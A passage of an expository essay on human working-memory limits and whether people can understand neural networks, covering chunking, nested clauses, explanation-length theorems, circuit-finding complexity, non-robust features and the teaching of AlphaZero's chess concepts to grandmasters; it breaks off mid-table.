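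Goodwin and Johnson-Laird think that people picture the alternatives instead. A learner starts with the four cases and drops any property that makes no difference. For type II, singing is irrelevant, which leaves "flies and swims" and "does neither". That is two alternatives to remember, compared with one for type I and four for type VI. The number of alternatives explained 57% of the variation in Feldman's data, which leaves a lot unexplained as well. (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008), in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, with Feldman among them, instead modelled people as weighing up many possible rules, and found good agreement with individual people's judgements.)

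In one experiment, people had to learn which positions of three switches turned on a light. Only 2% of their descriptions were the shortest possible formulas. Many used other ideas, such as two switches being "in the same position". One concept that every theory predicted would be hard was easy, because people described it as the switches being all on or all off, whereas a formula for it has to mention switches six times.

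The length of a description therefore depends on the words available, but having the words isn't enough to make a category easy to learn. Type IV is "at most one of the three" in English, yet people found it about as hard as type III, presumably because the phrase didn't occur to them while they were learning.

Most possible concepts have no short formula. Five properties allow 4.3 billion concepts, but there are only about 400,000 ways to write a formula with four or fewer mentions of those properties, even counting formulas that mean the same thing. So fewer than one in 10,000 concepts has such a formula. This follows from counting alone, so a richer vocabulary would only change which concepts get short descriptions. The count doesn't measure how often the concepts with long descriptions are useful.

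### Unfinished clauses

Nesting puts a different kind of load on memory. "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" is grammatical English, and it means that a dog chased a cat, the cat bit a rat, and the rat died. Most people can't follow it. To do so, they would need a stack, which is a list where the last item added is the first to be removed. Here, the items are subjects still waiting for a verb:

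| Words heard | Waiting for a verb |
|---|---|
| The rat | rat |
| the cat | rat, cat |
| the dog | rat, cat, dog |
| chased | rat, cat |
| bit | rat |
| died | none |

The stack reaches a depth of three, which should be manageable for someone who can hold four chunks. But the three subjects are hard to keep in order because they are all animals, and any of them could chase, bite or die.

Linguists call this centre-embedding, because each embedded clause sits in the middle of another clause. They count only the embedded clauses, so the sentence about the rat has a degree of two. Karlsson (2007), in *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses*, analysed 119 real examples with a degree of at least two, from seven European languages. The highest degree in writing was three, and even two was almost unknown in speech. The pattern of the rat sentence, in which each embedded clause describes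 a noun that is the object of that clause's verb, did not occur. Writers used easier patterns, as in "The rat that the cat that lives next door bit died".

These figures show what people produce, and people may be able to understand more than they write. But Karlsson argues that multiple centre-embedding emerged only with written language, in authors such as Aristotle and Cicero, which suggests that speakers can't easily manage it without a text in front of them.

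The same events are easy to follow in a different order: "The dog chased the cat that bit the rat that died." Each clause is complete before the next one adds to it, so the reader doesn't have to hold an unfinished clause in mind. Clauses also nest more deeply at the end of a sentence than in the middle. In *Multiple final embedding of clauses* (2010), Karlsson found that each further level, down to the fourth or fifth, is about one-seventh as common as the one before.

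Exceptions to exceptions work in the same way. "Birds that aren't penguins that aren't in aeroplanes fly" is nearly unreadable. But one can also write it as a list, to be read from the top until a line applies:

1. A penguin in an aeroplane flies.
2. Any other penguin does not.
3. Any other bird flies.

Each further exception adds a line at the top, but the reader still needs only one line at a time. So at least for a simple chain of exceptions, the memory load comes from how the statement is written, and rewriting it can reduce that load.

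### Beliefs about beliefs

People seem to manage more nesting when it involves other people's minds, as in "Anna thinks that Ben believes that Carla wants to leave". Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023) note in *Is recursive "mindreading" really an exception to limitations on recursive thinking?* that researchers commonly report five levels for this kind of nesting, compared with one or two for other kinds of recursive thinking. O'Grady, Kliesch and colleagues (2015) reported as many as seven in *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks*, and Jones, Trott and Bergen got the same result with both the original method and a stricter measure.

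Wilson and colleagues doubt that mindreading is such an exception. They argue that the usual tasks don't establish it, and conclude that thinking about nested beliefs is also effortful and limited. A task can overstate the ability if, for example, its two possible answers differ only in what Carla wants, because a person can then choose between them without remembering who believes what about her.

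The seven levels also aren't directly comparable with Karlsson's three because the grammar is different. "Anna thinks that Ben believes that Carla wants to leave" puts each new clause at the end, so the listener never has to wait for an earlier clause's verb. The listener does have to remember a chain of people in the right order, but this is closer to remembering a list than to keeping a stack. A story also makes the order easier to remember, because each person has a reason for what they think.

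### Chunking, expertise and paper

People can hold only a limited number of chunks in mind, so the easiest way to remember more is to make each chunk bigger. In Miller's example, most people can't repeat the sequence 101000100111001110 after hearing it once. But there are only eight possible groups of three digits, from 000 to 111, and someone who has learned to call them 0 to 7 can remember the sequence as 504716.

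Sidney Smith taught such codes to volunteers, who improved after five or ten minutes of study, but less than he had expected. He then trained himself until the translation was almost automatic, and could repeat about 40 zeros and ones. He did this without holding more chunks, since he could already remember 12 digits between 0 and 7, and 40 zeros and ones in groups of four make only ten chunks.

Experts group the material of their own field into larger units. A beginner in Morse code hears separate dots and dashes, but with practice starts to hear letters, then words, then whole phrases. In 1995 Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed that experts can also use long-term memory as an extension of working memory. On their account, an expert stores new information there almost as soon as it arrives, and keeps in mind only a few cues for retrieving it.

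Chunking a relation into one concept hides how its variables affect each other. *Planning Following Stroke*, which uses Halford's theory to study patients' ability to plan, gives speed as an example. A driver can read speed off a dial as one number instead of relating distance and time. But to work out what happens to the speed if the same journey takes twice as long, the driver has to unpack it into three variables again: speed, distance and time. Similarly, "penguin" is a convenient chunk for a flightless bird that swims, but working out what would change if it could fly requires unpacking the chunk.

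A person can instead split a task into steps and write down the results. In Halford's study, a four-way interaction was graphed as 16 bars, which form eight pairs. Subtracting within each pair gives eight differences, subtracting those gives four, then two, then one. That is 15 subtractions, each involving only two numbers. A five-way interaction takes 31. Anyone with a pencil and paper can therefore find the size and direction of an interaction that Halford's participants, who were trained researchers, could not interpret by looking at the graph.

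### Where the limit comes from

Psychologists agree that people can't hold much new material in mind, but disagree about why. Cowan argues that attention can hold only about four chunks at once. Others, such as Alan Baddeley, say the limit is on time, because memories fade within seconds unless people rehearse them. A third view is that items interfere with one another, in short-term memory just as in long-term memory. Some researchers think each task has its own limit and no general number exists.

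These views are hard to separate by experiment because they predict many of the same results. When someone forgets a digit after ten seconds, it may have faded, or later digits may have displaced it or become confused with it. Cowan calls the question of fading "nearly intractable" for this reason. He relies instead on many methods giving similar numbers, which would be surprising if each task had its own limit.

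A related proposal is that people have difficulty linking things to their roles. To remember that a mountain is larger than a molehill, a person has to link the mountain to the role of the larger thing and the molehill to the role of the smaller, because the reverse statement has the same parts. *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility* (2022) describes theories that people can hold only a few of these links in mind at a time. This would explain the rat sentence quite well, since the hard part is working out which animal did what.

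In *No Coincidence, George*, Frankland, Webb and colleagues offer a reason for so much interference. In their example, a test shows people coloured squares in different places and then asks whether one has changed colour. Performance drops sharply above four or five squares.

1. Suppose there are seven colours and seven places. A brain with a separate code for every combination would need 49 codes. One with codes for colours and codes for places needs only 14, and can represent a red square on the left even if it has never seen one there.
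2. It also helps to give similar things similar codes, so that what someone learns about red carries over to orange.
3. But these codes are shared. If a red square is on the left and a blue one on the right, all four codes are active at once, and something has to keep track of which colour belongs to which place. Similar codes are also easier to confuse.
4. The confusion grows with each further square, so the codes that are best for dealing with new things allow only a few of them at a time.

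The triangle of penguin, violin and Tuesday had the same problem, since it failed when all three were present at once. Frankland and colleagues built a model on these principles that covers remembering lists, identifying tones and estimating how many objects are in a display. They argue that one tradeoff explains the limits in all three, which would mean that Miller's sevens were not a coincidence.

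The proposal explains interference rather than competing with it, and it also explains chunking. Practice can create a code for a whole combination, such as FBI, which no longer has to share its parts with anything else. That code is useful only for FBI. A fixed number of slots in attention would also explain why chunking helps, so chunking alone can't show which view is right. On either view, a person can deal with only a few unfamiliar, related things at once.

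### One moment and many years

None of these experiments shows a limit on how much a person can come to understand in total. People learn tens of thousands of words, a few at a time, and each word then takes up one chunk however much it means. Similarly, a student can calculate the distance between two points in five dimensions by squaring the five differences in their coordinates, adding the squares one at a time and taking the square root, but probably can't picture the result. Halford says in the University of Queensland statement that we would not be able to understand a world with five dimensions, but the experiment on interactions is evidence only about understanding in the sense of being able to picture something.

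Splitting a task into steps replaces a limit on memory with a limit on time. The time needed depends more on the concept than on the number of properties. Type VI includes animals with an even number of the three properties, meaning none or two. With 20 properties, a formula for "an even number" made of "and", "or" and "not" mentions properties hundreds of times. Yet a child could check any case by turning a card over once for each property that is present and seeing which side is up at the end. A 20-way interaction also has 20 properties, but calculating it takes 1,048,575 subtractions, each involving only two numbers. At five seconds each, they would take about 182 eight-hour days.

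## Do human limits put a limit on explaining a network?

The limits on memory suggest an argument that people can never fully understand a capable network:

1. People can hold only a few items, and a few levels of nesting, in mind at once.
2. Understanding an explanation requires holding all of it in mind at once.
3. Every faithful explanation of a capable network is bigger than that.

Psychology experiments support the first premise, at least for unfamiliar items that a person has to relate to one another. The second is much more doubtful. People follow proofs, contracts and recipes that they couldn't repeat from memory, because they can look back at the page. Whether the third is true depends on how faithful the explanation has to be.

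### Rules on a screen

If the second premise were true, people would start making mistakes once an explanation outgrew their memory. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested how people use rules of different sizes. The rules described the tastes of imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on what they already knew. For example, one alien wants either spices or vegetables with grains if it is calm, or if it is nodding on a sunny day. A parallel set of experiments used medicines instead of food.

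Participants read three observations about an alien and answered three kinds of question. They had to choose a meal the alien would like, judge whether a suggested meal was suitable, or decide whether that judgement would change if one observation were different.

The researchers varied the number of lines (2, 5 or 10), the number of foods or drugs in each line (2 or 5), the number of newly defined concepts (1, 3 or 5) and how often each condition appeared (2 to 5 times). Some explanations gave each new concept a name, and others spelled out its definition every time. The table shows how much longer people took to reach a correct answer.

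| Change to the explanation | Extra seconds, food | Extra seconds, medicines |
|---|---|---|
| one more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| one more food or drug in each line | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| one more new concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| naming the new concepts | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| one more appearance of each condition | 0.9 | 1.9 |

New concepts and naming them had statistically significant effects in both settings. Length had significant effects in only one setting, and repetition had significant effects in neither.

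None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Ten lines with several terms each contain far more than four chunks, yet people could use them because the rules stayed on the screen. This is good evidence against the second premise, but only for modest explanations. Ten lines is not long, and each question was about a single alien, so nobody had to grasp the rules as a whole. Lage and colleagues also excluded more than half of their 900 recruits, mostly for failing the practice questions. In pilot studies, people who had to answer quickly were much less accurate.

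The kind of question mattered more than the size of the explanation. In the experiments on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about a changed observation than to choose a meal, and they made more mistakes. To answer a question about a change, a person has to work through the rules twice and compare the results. Predicting what a network would do if something were different is harder for the same reason.

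Surprisingly, named concepts slowed people down. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in an earlier version of the study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018). One of their rules defined "windy" as "checking the news or coughing" and used "windy" in a later line. People seemed to prefer one complicated line to several simple ones that relied on such definitions. A likely reason is that they had to find the definition, remember it and return to the line that used it. A name saves effort only once a person has learned it, so an explanation full of new names may be harder to use than a longer one in familiar words.

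### Rules from memory

Memory matters more when people can no longer see the explanation. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people to play a game using rules that a computer program had learned, then tested them without the rules. They proposed that such a rule helps only if it falls inside a "cognitive window" with two limits.

The first limit is on how complicated a rule people can learn. Ai and colleagues assume that a learner searches through possible rules, and they measure complexity by the size of that search. If a rule has $n$ clauses, and each clause follows one of $m$ templates with at most $j$ conditions, chosen from $p$ basic concepts, the number of possible rules is

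$$m^n\, p^{(1+j)n}$$

With four templates, two basic concepts and two conditions, there are 1,024 possible rules with two clauses, about a million with four and 34 billion with seven. One conjecture is that explaining a rule above a group's limit does harm, because people learn only part of it.

The second limit is on how much effort it takes to apply a rule. A computer following a rule keeps a stack of the steps it is working on, and the researchers add up the symbols in those steps. By this measure, a board with nine squares scores 10 and finding one legal move scores 34. They conjecture that a rule doesn't help if applying it takes as much effort as solving the problem with only the most basic information about the game.

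The game was noughts and crosses in disguise, with nine territories on three islands. The program had learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves:

- To win in one move, make a move that wins.
- To win in two, make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. (A pair is two of the three cells needed to win, with the third still empty.)
- To win in three, make a move that gives you exactly one pair. Once your opponent has blocked it, use the rule for winning in two.

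The one-move rule should not help because it saves no effort, but the two-move rule should help because it replaces looking ahead with counting pairs. The three-move rule contains the two-move rule and has seven clauses when written out.

Ai and colleagues compared two groups of 29 people recruited online. Both groups took a test, practised on nine positions with the correct answers, and took another test. One group also saw explanations in words and pictures during practice. These explanations improved results on two-move wins, made no clear difference on one-move wins, and worsened results on three-move wins.

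This is the pattern the conjectures predict, but it supports them only weakly. The researchers estimated the limit on complexity from the same experiments, by counting how much of the three-move rule people mentioned when they described their strategies, so the experiments can't also be an independent test of that limit. The estimate was two clauses for people recruited online and four for a small group of students. Three-move wins are also harder in other ways, and a study of 58 people could easily miss a small benefit on one-move wins. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had found no consistent effect, which Ai and colleagues attributed to people's familiarity with the game and the complexity of the explanations.

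The harm on three-move wins still matters because it suggests that a correct explanation can leave people worse off than no explanation. The second premise is therefore more plausible for someone who has to act from memory, such as an operator with a few seconds to respond to a failing system, than for a researcher examining a network, who can usually reread the explanation.

### Longer formulas for a unit

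The third premise is about the networks. In 2020 Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas measured how much better longer explanations of a unit fit. They extended Network Dissection from single concepts to formulas that combine concepts with "and", "or" and "not". Their program built each formula one concept at a time, keeping the best few candidates at each step. For one unit, it found the formula "(water or river) and not blue".

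The average overlap between units and their formulas rose from about 0.06 with one concept to about 0.10 with ten. Even a ten-concept formula, which is too long for most people to hold in mind, matched its unit poorly. Some formulas combined related concepts, such as water and river, while others combined concepts with no obvious connection.

Some of the improvement was inevitable, because a search that allows up to ten concepts can still return the best one-concept formula. The formulas may also be long only because the right concept was missing from the list, as "mine" and "yours" were in the first study of Othello-GPT. The fit could also be poor because Mu and Andreas tried to explain only a unit's highest activations. Biagio La Rosa and colleagues extended the method to lower activations in 2023. Researchers have since mostly used language models to describe units and features without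 a fixed list of concepts.

### Twelve conditions

Whether people can manage a long explanation depends on how it divides into parts. Suppose a wildlife centre releases a rescued bird only if all 12 of these conditions are true:

| The bird is healthy | It can look after itself | The site is safe |
|---|---|---|
| its eyes are clear | it finds food | the weather is mild |
| its wings are sound | it avoids cats | there is enough to eat |
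| its feathers are waterproof | it flies well | nobody hunts there |
| its weight is normal | it recognises its own species | others of its species live nearby |

Few people could remember 12 separate conditions after hearing them once. But "release a healthy bird that can look after itself at a safe site" groups them into three chunks of four, so nobody has to think about more than four things at a time.

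This works because each group affects the decision through a single yes-or-no answer. A rule of this kind is also short to write down. A group of four conditions has 16 possible cases, so 16 bits are enough to specify any rule for that group, and the three groups together take 48 bits. The rule for combining their three answers takes 8 bits. There are 5,775 ways to divide 12 conditions into three groups of four, so specifying the division takes 13 more bits. The total is 69 bits.

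Most rules cannot be divided up like this. Twelve yes-or-no conditions have $2^{12}$ = 4,096 possible cases, so a complete list of a rule's answers takes 4,096 bits. In any language chosen in advance, fewer than one rule in 1,000 has a description more than ten bits shorter than that list, by the same kind of counting as for concepts with five properties.

The count shows only that a short explanation is not guaranteed, not that networks learn such rules. A network's weights completely describe what it computes. A network with 100 weights of 16 bits each has only 1,600 bits of weights, so it can't compute most rules with 12 conditions. Training examples also come from a world with many regularities.

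### What complete faithfulness costs

In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) derive a general limit from this kind of counting. Their theorem relates a task's complexity, a network's performance on it, and the length of a completely faithful explanation.

Complexity here is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the right output from the input. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, because a very short program can print them. Performance depends on the probability $Q$ that the network gives to the right output. The penalty is $\log_2(1/Q)$, which is 0 bits when $Q$ is 1 and 10 bits when $Q$ is 1/1,024. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the network's probabilities to any desired precision.

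The proof treats the explanation as part of a program:

1. Use the explanation to calculate the probability of every possible output.
2. Give each output a code, with shorter codes for more probable outputs. An output with probability $Q$ needs about $\log_2(1/Q)$ bits.
3. Write down the explanation, followed by the code for the right output.
4. A fixed program can now read the explanation, work out the codes and recover the output.
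5. The explanation and the code together therefore work as a program that produces the output, so they can't be much shorter than the shortest such program.

This gives, apart from a constant and a small term for marking where the explanation ends,

$$\text{length of explanation} + \log_2\frac{1}{Q} \;\ge\; \text{complexity of the right output}.$$

The same inequality holds on average over many inputs. If the task is complex and the network performs it well, a completely faithful explanation has to be long. Suzuki and Wang call this a quadrilemma because a complex task, good performance, a short explanation and complete faithfulness can't all occur together.

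Suppose a network has learned one of the typical rules with 12 conditions and gives all 4,096 answers with certainty. The penalty is zero, so the explanation needs about 4,096 bits, or about 585 characters at 7 bits each. That is too much for working memory but fits easily on a page. With 20 conditions, the explanation would need over a million bits. That is more than four times the information in the record for memorising π, which is 70,000 digits, or 233,000 bits by Suzuki and Wang's conversion. With 30 conditions, it would need about a billion bits. Suzuki and Wang estimate that someone reading day and night could read 4 billion bits a year, so this explanation would take about three months to read.

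A complex output doesn't always require a long explanation. Suppose a program prints the results of 1,000 fair coin tosses. The results are complex because no short program could reproduce them. But each possible sequence had a probability of only 1 in $2^{1000}$ under the program, so the penalty is also 1,000 bits, and the inequality sets no minimum length for the explanation. "Toss a fair coin 1,000 times" explains the program completely. The first million digits of π look just as random, but their complexity is low because a short program can calculate them. A long explanation is necessary only when a network can predict something that no short program could produce. Suzuki and Wang note that the inequality would set no minimum if it used entropy, the average unpredictability of the outputs, instead of complexity.

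The limit for a single answer is also quite weak. An answer can't be much more complex than it is long, since a program can contain the answer and print it verbatim. For a chatbot's reply of 2,000 characters, the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the reply. A stronger result requires combining the answers to many questions into one long output, as in the example with 4,096 answers.

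Nobody knows how complex the tasks of real language models are in this sense. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that these tasks are very complex, partly because nobody has managed to write a short program that produces good text. Random facts like those that Allen-Zhu and Li invented are a clearer case, since they can't be compressed. If a model with seven billion weights stored such facts at 2 bits per weight, a completely faithful explanation would have to contain all 14 billion bits, which would take three and a half years to read without sleep. Reading the weights themselves, at 8 bits each, would take 14 years.

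Length alone is a poor measure of whether people can understand something. A phone book is too long to remember and can't be shortened much, but anyone can understand how it works. Suzuki and Wang consider a similar objection, that a long explanation might be easy to follow if it is regular, and rightly reply that a regular explanation has a shorter version. This reply doesn't apply to the phone book, because its numbers are arbitrary. If most of a network's complexity comes from stored facts, people might understand the rest and look up the facts when they need them.

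### Short explanations that are hard to find

A network may also have a short explanation that nobody can find. In 2024 Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied how much computation it takes to find the circuit behind a behaviour. A network with 100 units has $2^{100}$ possible sets of units. A computer that tested a billion sets a second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all.

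Adolfi and his co-authors proved that many versions of the problem of finding circuits in a network, including finding the smallest sufficient circuit, are intractable, so no known method is fast in every case. Some kinds of approximate answer are also intractable to find. Finding one circuit that works for every input can be harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit may mean testing an enormous number of inputs.

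These results concern the worst possible networks, and real ones may be easier. Some useful versions of the problem are also easy. For a single input, a researcher can remove the 100 units one at a time until the behaviour stops, then put the last unit back. The resulting circuit produces the behaviour but fails without that unit. This takes at most 100 tests, but the circuit may still contain many units that it doesn't need.

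Unlike the difficulty in the original argument, this one does not depend on human memory. A person with unlimited working memory would face the same search, and so would any computer program asked to explain a network.

### Explaining a network in parts

Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should stop aiming for completely faithful explanations and instead explain the parts of a network's behaviour that matter for a particular use. They also think rules for governing AI should assume explanations will always be incomplete.

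How much an incomplete explanation can cover depends on how regular the behaviour is. A typical rule with 12 conditions has almost no regularity, but an incomplete description of it can still be partly right. For nearly all such rules, the best 1,000-bit description, about a quarter of the full length, gets about 78% of the cases right, compared with 50% for guessing. If a few cases are much more common than the rest, a short description of those could be right far more often in practice.

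A partial explanation may leave out the part that matters, as it did when an adversary controlled the components missing from the short explanation of "The princess lost". Researchers should therefore state where a partial explanation applies and test it there. An explanation of a network's usual behaviour is not enough to show whether the network would ever do something dangerous.

A layered explanation tries to cover everything, but in steps small enough to follow. Some evidence suggests that the order of the steps matters. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, taught people with no programming background to sort objects by weight by repeatedly merging small sorted groups into larger ones. People understood the method better if they learned to merge two sorted groups before they learned to sort, and some worked out for themselves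 that they could divide a problem into smaller ones.

A layered explanation works only if each part has a simple effect on the rest. Suppose the wildlife centre also releases birds with a damaged wing if the site has no cats. "Healthy" is then no longer an adequate summary, because the decision depends on which health condition failed and on a fact about the site. A few such exceptions are manageable, but if every condition interacts with several others, the three chunks are useless. Neural networks may have this problem because of superposition.

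People can also leave the details to software, as with the logic solver that checked a rule about robots. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues used computer-assisted proofs to guarantee a minimum accuracy for small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. Such a guarantee can be proved without understanding the network, by running it on every possible input. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations led to better guarantees. But small errors with no apparent structure added up, which the researchers considered a major obstacle to short proofs.

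Software therefore helps most when people already have a good idea of what to check. It can confirm that a rule holds for millions of cases no person will read, but someone still has to choose the rule and understand its terms.

In 2025 Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi named the hope behind this work the principle of explanatory optimism. They argue that trained networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. The principle is roughly that humans can understand the explanations that matter. They present it as a conjecture, and argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if it is true. This gives researchers a reason to work as if the principle were true, but it isn't evidence for the principle.

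People can write things down, learn new concepts and build on what they already understand, so the limits on memory don't refute the principle. The inequality that Suzuki and Wang proved doesn't refute it either, since an explanation can cover everything important about a network without reproducing every probability. The principle would fail if the important parts of a network interacted so much that people couldn't divide the explanation into steps, or if those parts depended on concepts that people couldn't learn.

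## Could a network use concepts that people do not have?

A network can easily use concepts that nobody has named, and one chess program seems to use some that world champions had to study. So far, nobody has shown that a network uses a concept that people cannot learn.

These are separate cases:

- Unnamed concepts have no word of their own, but people understand them as soon as someone points them out. For example, Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue. English speakers don't, but they see the difference without any training.
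- Learnable concepts take effort. A strong chess player may miss a certain kind of plan at first and find it after studying examples.
- Ungraspable concepts would stay out of reach however long a person studied and whatever the teacher tried.

A sorting experiment could help distinguish concepts that people already have but haven't named from concepts they could learn. Researchers would show people some inputs that activate a feature and some that don't, then ask them to sort new ones. If people succeed immediately, they already had the concept. If they improve with practice, and improve more than people who practised on something else, the concept is learnable.

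If people taught a network's concept from examples never improve, the concept may be beyond them, but the teaching may also have been bad, or the feature may be a mixture of several ordinary concepts. The best evidence that people can't grasp the concept would be that another network quickly learns it from the same examples while many people, taught in several ways, still do no better than guessing. Experimenters also have to decide which tools people may use. Few people could see at a glance whether an animal has an even number of 20 properties, but a child could find out by turning a card over once for each property the animal has and checking which side ends up facing up.

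### The case for alien representations

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, propose that language models may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call these xeno-representations. For a given model, $M$ is the set of all distinctions it represents and uses, and $H$ is the part of $M$ that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. The xeno-representations are whatever remains:

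$$X = M \setminus H$$

This definition depends on which concepts people have now, so $X$ can include representations of concepts that have no name, concepts that people could learn, and concepts that people could never grasp. A representation would no longer belong to $X$ once people learned its concept.

To show that there is room for such representations, Pierucci and colleagues compare the number of possible distinctions with the number of possible descriptions. The argument uses a theorem by the mathematician Georg Cantor, and one way to set it out is this:

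1. Treat the activations in a layer as exact real numbers, so that the layer has infinitely many possible states.
2. Count any division of those states into two groups as a property. "Unit 17 is above 0.5" is a property, and so is an arbitrary scattering of states.
3. A description is a finite string of symbols, so one can put all possible descriptions in a numbered list, with the shortest first.
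4. Choose a different state for each description. Build a property that includes the first state only if the first description doesn't apply to it, the second state only if the second description doesn't apply to it, and so on.
5. This property differs from every description on the list in at least one state, so it has no description.

(Step 4 seems to describe the property after all. But following it requires a complete rule for what every description means, and the language of the descriptions can't express that rule.)

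The mathematics is right, but it reveals almost nothing about networks, because a pendulum also has infinitely many possible states and therefore properties that nobody can describe. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most such properties are arbitrary and that only experiments can show which ones a model uses.

No real network can use a property that has no finite description, because a network's weights are a finite list of digits. If a later part of the network distinguishes some states from others, the weights it uses to do so describe that distinction. The description may be millions of digits long and useless to a reader, but the argument concerns only properties with no finite description.

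Pierucci and colleagues also give a weaker version for real computers, which store activations with limited precision. The number of states is then finite, so one can describe any property by listing the states that have it, but the list may be impractically long. As with the rules for releasing rescued birds, most possible properties have no short description.

But a network can use only some of these properties. Twenty units that are either on or off allow $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ possible distinctions. A single threshold unit reading them can make fewer than $2^{400}$ of these distinctions, so 400 bits are enough to specify any distinction it makes.

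### Looking only where the labels are

Pierucci and colleagues have a better argument, which is that researchers' methods are designed to find familiar concepts, so the published findings are a biased sample. A probe needs a human label, and Network Dissection needed a list of visual concepts. Even when a method finds features without labels, researchers usually judge the features by whether someone can label them. Pierucci and colleagues use this bias to explain why researchers keep finding familiar concepts when networks could represent things in a vast number of ways. They compare the puzzle to Enrico Fermi's question about why nobody has seen any aliens.

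Probes can clearly find only the concepts that researchers look for. Researchers nearly missed the simplest description of how Othello-GPT represents the board because they had labelled the discs by colour. The Jacobian lens can find only directions tied to words. But researchers have also found plenty that they can't label. Most of the nonzero weights in the sparse transformers had no readable rule, and most of the variance in Claude's activations was outside the J-space. Nobody knows how much of this reflects concepts that people do not have, how much reflects ordinary concepts that the methods have divided up badly, and how much is noise.

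Pierucci and colleagues propose three tests for a candidate xeno-representation:

1. Researchers can find the same internal structure again across a defined range of inputs.
2. Changing the structure changes the network's later computation or its output.
3. The available methods of describing it give poor or inconsistent descriptions, even though the structure itself is stable.

They sensibly recommend comparing each intervention with a random one of the same size and confirming its effects on new data. But they give only hypothetical examples, not a real candidate. One is a feature that is active on a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that fails to resolve as expected, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes a program's result. "An expectation that turns out to be wrong" roughly fits all four cases, but the model might be grouping them by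 something more precise.

Familiar concepts can also pass the first two tests, so identifying an unfamiliar one depends mostly on the third, which is the least reliable. The component that was active both in text about women and in scientific writing has no good label, but it may combine two ordinary concepts. A description can also be poor because the describer isn't capable enough. In Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test, stronger language models found rules for more weights. A candidate that passed all three tests would therefore still need a sorting experiment with people.

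### Patterns that people do not see

The clearest evidence that networks use patterns people don't perceive comes from image classifiers. Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to notice can make a classifier label a dog as a cat. Many researchers regarded these "adversarial examples" as glitches. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested another explanation, which was that the changes contain real information about cats:

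1. They trained a classifier on ordinary photographs.
2. They altered each photograph slightly so that the classifier gave a wrong answer, for example "cat" for a dog. To people, it still looked like a dog.
3. They labelled each altered photograph with the wrong answer.
4. They trained a new network on these photographs alone, nearly all of which looked mislabelled to people.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

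The new network did much better than guessing. It could have learned about cats from a picture of a dog labelled "cat" only through the tiny alterations, so these must contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats. Ilyas and colleagues called such patterns non-robust features, because they help predict the right label but small changes to the image can reverse them.

A pattern could be both useful and invisible to people. Suppose photographs have 10,000 pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. Cat photographs are on average 0.01 brighter at every pixel than dog photographs, and each pixel also varies at random by about 0.1, so a single pixel is nearly useless for telling them apart. Over all the pixels, however, the difference adds up to 100, while the random variation adds up to only about 10, because independent variations mostly cancel out. A classifier that adds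 up the brightness would almost never be wrong. Darkening every pixel of a cat photograph by 0.01, which nobody would notice, would make the classifier label it "dog".

People could use this invented pattern with a light meter and describe it in one sentence. A real pattern might be slightly brighter at thousands of pixels and slightly darker at thousands of others, so that the only accurate description is the full list of pixels and changes. People could still apply it with a calculator, much as they can use a phone book. Non-robust features therefore show that a network's categories can depend on things people can't see, but not that people couldn't understand those things.

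Not every adversarial example contains such a pattern. In 2019, Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that did not help a new network classify ordinary images. Researchers have since trained classifiers that are harder to fool, usually with some loss of accuracy, but the problem remains. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect adversarial examples to persist and use them as evidence against the idea that larger models will eventually share all of people's concepts.

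### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero is a good place to look for concepts that people could learn, because it plays chess better than any person. McGrath and colleagues had looked for human concepts in it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have, then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

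They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger would be expected to score about 61% against the weaker. The selection then went as follows:

1. AlphaZero explores many possible continuations before it moves. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had considered.
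2. They searched for a direction in the activations, using as few units as possible, along which the positions in the preferred continuation scored higher than those in the worse ones. (If a plan works by avoiding something, the scores should be lower instead.) Each such direction was a candidate concept.
3. They found positions that illustrated each candidate and used them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero. Before this training, the earlier version chose the same move as the final one in fewer than 20% of these positions. It then had to improve on positions it hadn't seen. The teachability stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
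4. They tried to reconstruct each remaining direction from directions typical of AlphaZero's games, and again from directions typical of grandmasters' games. They kept a candidate only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This eliminated another 27.1%.

Fewer than 2% of the candidates remained. The last step makes it likely that a concept is more common in AlphaZero's games than in human ones, but it can't rule out that someone has thought of it.

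Four grandmasters, all of whom had won world championship titles, then took part in the experiment. They solved one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to it, and then solved a new set based on the same concepts. Each player's puzzles covered three or four of the concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The players never saw a name or description for any concept.

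| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
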